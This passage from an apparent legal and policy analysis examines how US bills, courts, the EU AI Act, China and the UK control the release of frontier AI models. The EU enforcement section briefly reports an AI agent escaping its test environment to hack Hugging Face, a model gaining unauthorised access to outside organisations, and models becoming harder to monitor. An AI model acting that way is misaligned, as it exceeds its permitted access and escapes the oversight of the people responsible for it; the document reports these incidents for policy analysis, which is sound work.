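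The developer might do better by showing that a rival's public model could carry out the same attack, as Anthropic argued in June about the flaws Fable had found. The bill is unclear on this point because it covers help with a cyber weapon only if the help is "not publicly available", but its exemption for public information counts only sources "other than a foundation model". A drafter should decide whether a developer may release a dangerous model because one already on the market can give the same help.

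Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluators would also report to Commerce within 72 hours, but Commerce would then have to go to court. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within a day in urgent cases, but persuading the judge that the risk was imminent would be harder. Three successes against a simulation, with the safeguards off, would be weak evidence of imminent risk, so the model would probably launch on time.

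### Prior approval or an emergency stop?

None of these three bills requires approval for every frontier release. Supporters of prior approval can argue that developers should have to produce the evidence because they know far more about their models than anyone else does. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September, which includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, argued that companies cannot be trusted to set their own safety rules. It asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, though not for licensing by name. A single approval rule would also treat developers more equally than the private letters and requests of 2026 did.

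The strongest objection to requiring approval before release is that approval is only as reliable as the tests behind it. If no test can show that a model is safe, officials must either refuse harmless models or approve dangerous ones on weak evidence, and their approval may then make people less careful. A legislature can partly address this by requiring approval only for models above a capability threshold, where the possible harm is large enough to justify some mistaken refusals.

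An emergency stop lets most models reach the public without waiting for an official's approval. If a court must order the stop, the government also has to show its evidence to a judge, whom the president cannot dismiss. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had to withdraw two products after receiving what it described as only verbal evidence. Even Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before the withdrawal, argued that governments should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments.

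But a court can act only on evidence that someone has already found, and a judge may have little basis for choosing between two technical experts who disagree. A model can also cause harm before the hearing. Mandatory testing before release would give the court evidence, and a judge could appoint a neutral expert, but both would bring back some of the delay that an emergency stop is meant to avoid.

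Opponents of both systems argue that delay is expensive. Suppose a month's wait costs a developer and its customers $500 million. If the model could do at most $1 billion of damage, the wait is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of that damage by more than 50 percentage points. If the model could do $100 billion of damage, the threshold falls to 0.5 percentage points. The cost of delay is therefore a good reason not to review ordinary models, but not a good reason to exempt a model that might help cause a pandemic. Foreign competition adds to that cost, but uncertainty about restrictions also drives customers away. In an August letter released by Senator Warner's office (2026), senators warned that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" could make Chinese models look more predictable than American ones.

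Regulation may also entrench large companies, which can spread the cost of audits over more sales. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's June proposals would bring accusations of trying to lock in its own dominance. The usual remedy is to exempt smaller firms, as the FRONTIER Act does by reserving its licensed evaluators for the largest developers. But exemptions based on revenue create a gap. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion on AI but had no product would not count as a "large" developer under the bill, because it must exceed both a spending and a revenue threshold. Spending alone would be a better test, since a model's danger does not depend on its sales.

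Political misuse is a more serious objection, especially to prior approval, because a developer that needs permission might give in to a president's demands without contesting them. Published criteria, written reasons and quick access to a judge would make such misuse harder. The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons for final orders and notice to Congress of every order within three days, but Commerce would not have to publish a provisional order. Supporters of regulation can fairly reply that officials already had this kind of influence over developers in 2026, with fewer limits than any of these bills would impose.

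The case for prior approval is much stronger for open weights than for hosted models, because an emergency order cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A statute could therefore require approval before anyone publishes the weights of a model above a capability threshold, and rely on emergency orders for hosted models. The FRONTIER Act requires less. It lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new risk assessment and a published report. The developer can publish that report on the same day as the weights.

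## Meeting constitutional objections

Developers could challenge a rule that requires approval before anyone publishes model weights under the First Amendment, which prohibits the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". They would argue that weights are speech and that the government cannot require a licence to publish them. Developers can also object that a rule takes their property or denies them a fair hearing, and those objections apply even if a model is not speech.

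### Are model weights speech?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether computer code is speech. The main lower-court cases began in the 1990s, when US export rules required a licence to publish encryption software. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that the licensing system violated the First Amendment because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. The panel did not extend this protection to object code, the form that a computer runs. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* is not binding.

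In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted a program that defeated DVD copy protection. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock discs rather than any idea it expressed.

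*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights, because engineers discuss algorithms with each other but nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. It also argues that weights resemble object code because they are instructions to a machine. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a film on a disc is also a series of numbers that only a machine can read, and the First Amendment clearly protects films. A better distinction is that weights provide a general tool, whereas a disc always plays the film its makers intended.

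A developer could argue that weights are speech because it chose the model's behaviour deliberately and because researchers learn from studying published weights. A court may not need to decide this. Using the reasoning in *Corley*, it could assume that weights are speech and still uphold a rule because of what the weights can do.

### Is a model's output speech?

A company that hosts its model publishes no weights, so its free-speech claim depends mainly on the model's output. The first federal court to consider whether such output is speech left the question open. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over the death of her 14-year-old son. Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reported, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it. The case settled before she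 could return to the question, according to *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026). Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025) contrasts *Garcia* with a Georgia state court ruling that suggested chatbot output could be expressive speech.

Later cases have not settled the question either. A widow suing OpenAI says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence, which she disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose ruled that the First Amendment does not protect a social media company's algorithmic recommendations, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026). That ruling might help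 a government argue that automated output is not always speech, but recommending a post is quite different from writing an answer.

Courts will probably protect a lot of chatbot output as the speech of the people who use it. If someone writes a political leaflet with a model's help, the leaflet is still that person's speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept this argument, although they doubt that a model will have speech rights of its own. Denying all protection would also let the government control what chatbots say about politics. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives the example of a law requiring chatbots to recognise only two genders. Such a law would favour one viewpoint, which courts almost never allow.

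A rule about whether a model can break into a network without human help is much easier to defend, because it concerns conduct. A rule about toxins is harder to defend, because instructions for making a toxin are information. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods such as using international law. But the Court required a stronger justification than it would for an ordinary rule about conduct, because whether the plaintiffs broke the law depended on what they said. A toxin rule might need a similar justification. The government could justify the rule with an uplift study showing that the model helps novices more than the internet does.

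FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) raises a further objection to rules that dictate a model's safeguards, arguing that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about design and safeguards. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites with a message she opposed. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) suggests that a developer might make a similar claim, since language models are "in a sense built out of expression". The objection would be good if the government ordered that a model praise it, but weak if the order were that a model not help users build a nerve agent.

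### Is prior approval a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a ban imposed before publication, and courts presume that it is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, however, a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped that case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on it.

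Mark and Scher distinguish "classic" prior restraints, such as classifying AI research, from "administrative" ones, in which an agency follows set procedures to license a release. They expect courts to treat limits on releasing models as administrative and to allow them if the procedures are fair.

The main case on those procedures is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to get a censorship board's permission before showing a film. The Supreme Court struck down this system and set three conditions for any similar one. The censor must either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed time. The court must then rule promptly. The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.

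*Freedman* may not apply to every release rule. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large events in a park without these safeguards, because the permits did not depend on what anyone planned to say. The city still needed standards clear enough for a court to check its decisions. A government could compare a hacking test to the park permit, but a test for toxin instructions looks more like the film board's review in *Freedman*, because it examines what the model says. A drafter who is unsure which case applies can include the *Freedman* safeguards.

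Anthropic's draft bill comes close to doing so by requiring a judge's agreement. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders are riskier, because in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971) the Supreme Court gave customs officials only 14 days to start a case over allegedly obscene imports. Testing a frontier model takes longer than reviewing photographs, which might justify more time. The secret criteria the government used in 2026 would be harder to defend, because a court cannot easily check a decision against a standard the developer has never seen.

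Developers also need to sue quickly. The developer xAI challenged a Minnesota law on apps that make fake nude images. In 2026 a federal judge held that xAI's delay of almost three months in suing undermined its claim of irreparable harm to free speech, according to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026). A court could reach the same conclusion about a company that spends months negotiating over a delayed release before it sues.

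### How closely would a court examine the rule?

If a rule depends on the content of speech, courts normally apply strict scrutiny. The government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. If the rule burdens speech regardless of its content, courts apply intermediate scrutiny. The government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the rule must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

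*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the best recent example of how this works in a national security case. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's aim of stopping China from collecting data on about 170 million American users did not depend on what they posted. The Court upheld the law without dissent. It accepted Congress's predictions about the danger and did not require proof that China had already misused the data.

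That would help a government that wants to hold back a model before it has harmed anyone. But the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow, and it depended heavily on a foreign adversary's control of TikTok, which an American developer doesn't have in common with the app. Congress had also spent years investigating TikTok and had passed a statute naming it, whereas officials stopped Anthropic's models in June 2026 with a private letter.

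The scope of the rule would also have to match the danger. A ban on publishing the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would block many harmless models to stop a few dangerous ones. A rule that used training computation to decide which models to test, and test results to decide which to hold back, would burden much less speech.

### Can the government require safety reports?

A duty to publish safety reports compels a developer to speak, even if it doesn't delay a release. The most favourable precedent for such duties is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which concerned an Ohio rule requiring lawyers who advertised "no fee" cases to mention that clients might still owe costs. The Supreme Court said the government may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the duty is reasonably related to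 preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. The D.C. Circuit has since extended this test to disclosures that serve other purposes, such as country-of-origin labels on meat.

The Supreme Court limited *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post notices about free or low-cost abortions from the state. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*'s easier test because the notices concerned the state's services, not the centres' own, and a highly controversial subject. A developer's report on its own model avoids the first objection, but the second could still apply if the developer has to take a position on a disputed risk.

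*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) threatens safety reports more directly. California had required social media companies to explain twice a year how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports were not commercial speech and that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny, because it made companies take positions on controversial subjects. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had objected to making businesses assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content. Developers could use both decisions against a law like SB 53, which requires them to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

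California could reply that both cases concerned companies' opinions about lawful speech, while the chance that a model will help with a cyberattack is an ordinary question of product safety. The Ninth Circuit has also accepted some reporting duties. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), it upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report on large price increases.

The outcome of a case may therefore depend on how the duty is worded. A law can require a developer to report a fact about its product, such as "The model took over the test network in three of ten attempts," and leave officials to decide whether the model "poses an unacceptable risk to society," which is an opinion the developer may not share.

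### Do disclosure and access take trade secrets?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that such property can include trade secrets. To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data on them. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed that the EPA would keep such data confidential if the company marked it as a trade secret. The Court held that disclosing this data could be a taking. But Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because it chose to submit that data knowing that the EPA might disclose it.

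A legislature can therefore reduce the risk by stating in advance what the government will publish. But developers have a good reply in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where the Supreme Court said that selling ordinary produce, such as raisins, is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for property, and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A developer would compare its model to raisins. The government's comparison with pesticides is more convincing for a model that has shown dangerous capabilities than for frontier models in general.

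In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts health law that made tobacco companies submit the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish them. A statute that made developers publish their training methods or the details of their filters could be challenged on the same grounds. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by letting developers remove trade secrets from published reports.

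Giving officials access to a model is less of a threat, because a secret keeps most of its value if the government protects it. The danger is a leak, which officials could make less likely by testing the model on the developer's computers instead of taking a copy of the weights. If a disclosure amounted to a taking, the usual remedy would be compensation, so this objection is more likely to cost the federal government money than to stop it from testing models.

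### What notice and hearing must a developer get?

The government must follow a fair procedure before it deprives a company of liberty or property. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with more procedure, and the government's interest in acting without that procedure. A developer whose model is already on sale clearly has such an interest. For a new model, the developer has a stronger claim to a hearing if the statute requires officials to allow the release of any model that passes than if it lets them refuse at will. Mark and Scher advise legislators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

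Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a hearing can prevent a mistake. The Pentagon wanted access to the company's models for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company and, days later, formally designated it a supply chain risk.

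Anthropic won in California in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had violated due process by acting without giving Anthropic notice or a chance to respond. The Pentagon's whole justification was in a four-page memo, which mainly claimed that Anthropic might switch off or alter its models during military operations. But the company had no access to models after the Pentagon deployed them, and Judge Rita Lin wrote that it could readily have corrected this misunderstanding if officials had asked.

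Lin held that, without an emergency, the government must notify a company before labelling it a security risk, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply at least in writing. She relied partly on *Hesai*, an August 2026 D.C. Circuit decision that required the Pentagon to take similar steps before labelling a firm a "Chinese military company". For a frontier model, this would mean giving the developer the test results and a few days to point out errors. The verbal evidence that Anthropic said it received before withdrawing Fable would probably not be enough.

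In a real emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. It can freeze a suspected terrorist group's assets without warning, for example, because the group might otherwise move the money. Similarly, a developer planning to release a model's weights could publish them before an order took effect if it were warned. For a hosted model that has not been released, officials could often hold a quick hearing before the launch date. For models already in use, *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a useful precedent. The Supreme Court let inspectors close dangerous mines immediately under a statute that required officials to answer a mine owner's request for temporary relief within five days.

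### When is a safety decision retaliation?

Even a well-drafted release rule is unlawful if officials use it to punish a critic. Lin also ruled that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the memo said the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials were still negotiating a contract, which Lin thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

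In September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in a separate case about a designation under another statute. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority opinion at length. The two judges in the majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. They noted that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million during the years when the company was arguing for limits on AI. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation, and did not address the free-speech claim.

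On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

The majority's timeline explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, but it poorly explains Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with the company, including work unrelated to the military. That order was part of the California case. For an official deciding on a release, the safest evidence of motive is a standard published before the dispute and a test result showing that the model fails it. An order issued a day after a chief executive's critical essay, without a test result to support it, is open to a retaliation claim.

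### A rule that could survive

Suppose Congress wants to control the release of open weights that could help someone attack critical infrastructure. It could hold hearings on the danger and then require a published test of hacking ability for models above a compute threshold. An agency would have 14 days after the test to clear the model or ask a federal court to block its release, and the developer could release the weights if the agency did neither. The agency would give the developer its unclassified evidence and keep the developer's trade secrets confidential. An emergency order could take effect immediately but would expire within days unless a judge extended it.

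A rule like this would have a good chance of surviving even if a court treated weights as speech. It would be more vulnerable if it tested for toxin instructions instead of hacking, because it would then depend on what the model tells people. If it tested for political bias, a court would probably strike it down. Congress should also say that the rest of the statute stands if a court strikes down one part, so that losing the power to block open weights would not end the testing of hosted models.

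As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether publishing a frontier model's weights is speech, or whether *Freedman* applies to an agency that licenses models. No appeals court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot's output is speech, or whether a developer must publish its assessment of catastrophic risk. The supply chain cases leave these questions open. Lin expressly declined to rule on Anthropic's claims of content and viewpoint discrimination, and the D.C. Circuit majority treated the case as a contract dispute.

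## Powers in the European Union, China, the United Kingdom and South Korea

China comes closest to requiring prior approval, because a company generally has to satisfy officials before it opens a generative AI service to the public. The European Union requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and report risks, but lets them release a model without approval. South Korea imposes similar duties with much smaller penalties, and the United Kingdom relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

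### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use, such as screening job applicants, or if it is part of a product that already has its own safety law, such as a lift or a medical device. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, the provider self-certifies by doing the assessment itself and signing a declaration. Some biometric systems and many regulated products need a certificate from an outside body, which is closer to prior approval.

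A frontier model is not a high-risk system just because it is powerful. If a company builds a recruitment tool on top of one, only the tool needs the assessment. American medical device law works the same way.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, postponed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) lists the new dates for the high-risk rules. The Omnibus did not postpone enforcement against general-purpose models. It expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

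| Date | What begins to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
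| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems with a listed use |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products |

### What a frontier developer must do before an EU release

Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act cover general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "systemic risk", which roughly means that its advanced capabilities could cause harm across the EU. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

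Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most capable. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Delaying safety work while waiting for an answer is therefore risky. The notification may reach officials months before a release, but it doesn't start a waiting period.

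*Article 53* (European Commission) requires technical documentation, including test results, which the AI Office can ask to see. Developers of open models are exempt from this duty unless the model has systemic risk. Article 54 requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before they release a model. *Article 55* (Future of Life Institute) contains the main safety duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and cyberattack. The Act sets no pass mark for these duties. For example, it requires a developer to test how well its model can hack but does not limit that ability.

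Most of these duties depend on "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time, whether through a download, a hosted service or an app. The Commission's guidelines also count some internal uses, such as running a model for a process essential to a service the company sells. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, and it may read the term more narrowly.

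### The Code of Practice

Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the current one, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns Article 55's brief wording into detailed commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

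A signatory must write a safety framework and confirm it at least two weeks before the release. For each main risk, the framework defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin in case its tests missed something or users get round the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must either hold the model back or improve the safeguards and assess the risk again. Because each company sets its own tiers, one might release a model that another would withhold.

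The company explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The text of the Code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the report to include:

- the reasons why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test
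- a comparison of the risks with the safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why the company did not use one

The report gives the AI Office much more than California receives under SB 53, without redactions unless national security law requires them. But it is due only by the time of release, and a company acting in good faith can send it up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the company must provide an interim report that explains its reasons for going ahead but need not include the test results. A developer could therefore launch a model on 1 March 2027 and send the full report on 22 March. After that, it must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. It must also update the report before releasing a deliberate change that undermines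 the original reasons.

The Code also gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death. These deadlines are mostly shorter than California's, and the Code would cover many thefts of model weights that California's definition of an incident leaves out.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Samwald and colleagues state that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken Article 55. A company that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies. European standards, once they exist, will have a stronger effect, because the law will presume that a company following them complies with the duties they cover.

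### How the Commission can stop a model

The Commission can demand documents under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer complies, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* (European Commission) lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access to the model, which can include its source code.

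*Article 93* (European Commission) says the Commission "may request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that would be $600 million, far more than California's maximum for a violation. The Commission can also fine companies for giving misleading answers or refusing access.

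Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article attaches no such condition to withdrawing the model, which is a harsher step. Read literally, it would allow a withdrawal without an evaluation. Relying on that reading would be risky for officials, because measures must be "necessary and appropriate" and a developer could ask the EU's courts to review whether a withdrawal was proportionate.

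The Commission also probably cannot demand access to a model before release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, August 2026) reported that it can, but Article 92 does not mention unreleased models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission could reply that Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development", and that developers must notify the Commission of some models before release. Those provisions better support a duty on developers to do safety work early than a right for officials to run their own tests early. The power to withdraw a model is therefore best understood as an emergency measure for use after release.

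### The first four months of EU enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said officials wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

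OpenAI and Anthropic came under closer scrutiny because of incidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen adds that by then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

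In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission's independent experts held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). In November, officials asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. They also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have ordered an evaluation, restricted a model or fined anyone under these powers.

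The investigation may show how far the Act covers a developer's own testing. Lawyers told reporters that the research exemption puts such testing outside the Act. Article 2(8) does exempt testing before a model reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that an agent inside another company's servers is in the real world. However, the Act defines testing in real world conditions as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an accidental escape. The Commission has a stronger case if the same model was already on sale in the EU, because the developer would then have Article 55 duties for that model regardless of what else it was doing with the model.

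Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. Before its new powers began, it had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for a safety unit of 100 people. An open letter to EU leaders in November, summarised by Uuk, objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including test results.

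So far, European privacy regulators have done more to keep chatbots off the market than the AI Office has. In 2023, Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month, and in June Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish regulator said it had received too little information about privacy. These cases show how quickly a regulator can act under an established law, but privacy law would be little use against a model that was dangerous only because it was good at hacking.

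### China's assessment and filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Officials apply this broadly enough to include most public chatbots.

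The provider tests its own service, or hires someone to do it, and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). If the provider does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the people in charge of the assessment must sign the report. Provincial officials review the application and can test the model themselves before the application goes to the national office. A company that builds an app on a model another company has already filed usually completes a simpler registration.

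Chinese law calls this a filing rather than a licence, but in practice it is prior approval, and a provider that opens its service without completing the filing is breaking the rules. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public on 31 August 2023, after the authorities cleared a first group. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were putting large numbers of questions to companies' models, and that one company had failed at first without getting a clear reason. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

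The CAC can also act after launch. The Measures let authorities suspend a service for serious violations and block services from abroad that break Chinese rules. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, the CAC dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that it considered unlawful, including some that had not completed the filing.

### China's numerical pass marks

The standard behind the assessment is the clearest example in force of numerical pass marks for generative AI. China's cybersecurity standards committee published it in February 2024 as a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over in November 2025 and kept the same basic design. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but a provider that wants to complete its filing has little reason to ignore it. TC260-003 sets these minimum figures:

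| What the provider tests | Size of question bank | Size of sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
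| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

A model that refused every question would pass the first of the two refusal tests but fail the second, so a provider can't comply by making its chatbot useless. The questions the chatbot should answer include ordinary ones about China's political system, history and culture, which a cautious company might otherwise block.

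The standard lists 31 risks, and almost all concern content. Eight are classed as violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image, although this group also includes promoting terrorism. Nine concern discrimination. The others include infringing copyright, revealing personal information and giving unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A government elsewhere could use the same method for questions about toxins.

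The standard does not test how well a model can break into a network or whether it would evade its developer's control. TC260-003 tells providers to pay attention to such long-term dangers, and mentions malware and biological and chemical weapons, but sets no test or pass mark for them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, discusses misuse for weapons and loss of control in more detail, but it is guidance.

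The pass marks would also be much too low for catastrophic risks. A model can give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass, even before allowing for sampling error of about two percentage points. It can also answer 15 of the 300 questions that it should refuse. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, each of which does limited harm, but a model that answered one in twenty requests for help with a nerve agent would be dangerous because someone could keep asking until it answered. Each provider also builds its own question bank, so two companies with the same score may have taken tests of quite different difficulty. The officials' own questions partly compensate for this, but outsiders cannot see them.

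China's rules apply to services, not to models themselves. The Interim Measures exempt research and development that does not serve the mainland public. A Chinese company that posts model weights for anyone in the world to download is not obviously offering a service to that public, so the rules may not cover open weights.

### The United Kingdom's voluntary tests

A developer can release a frontier model in the United Kingdom without telling the government. The AI Security Institute tests models before release only when developers agree, and it has no power to demand access or delay a launch. The government promised in July 2024 to regulate developers of the most powerful models by law, but no such law appears to have passed by early December 2026.

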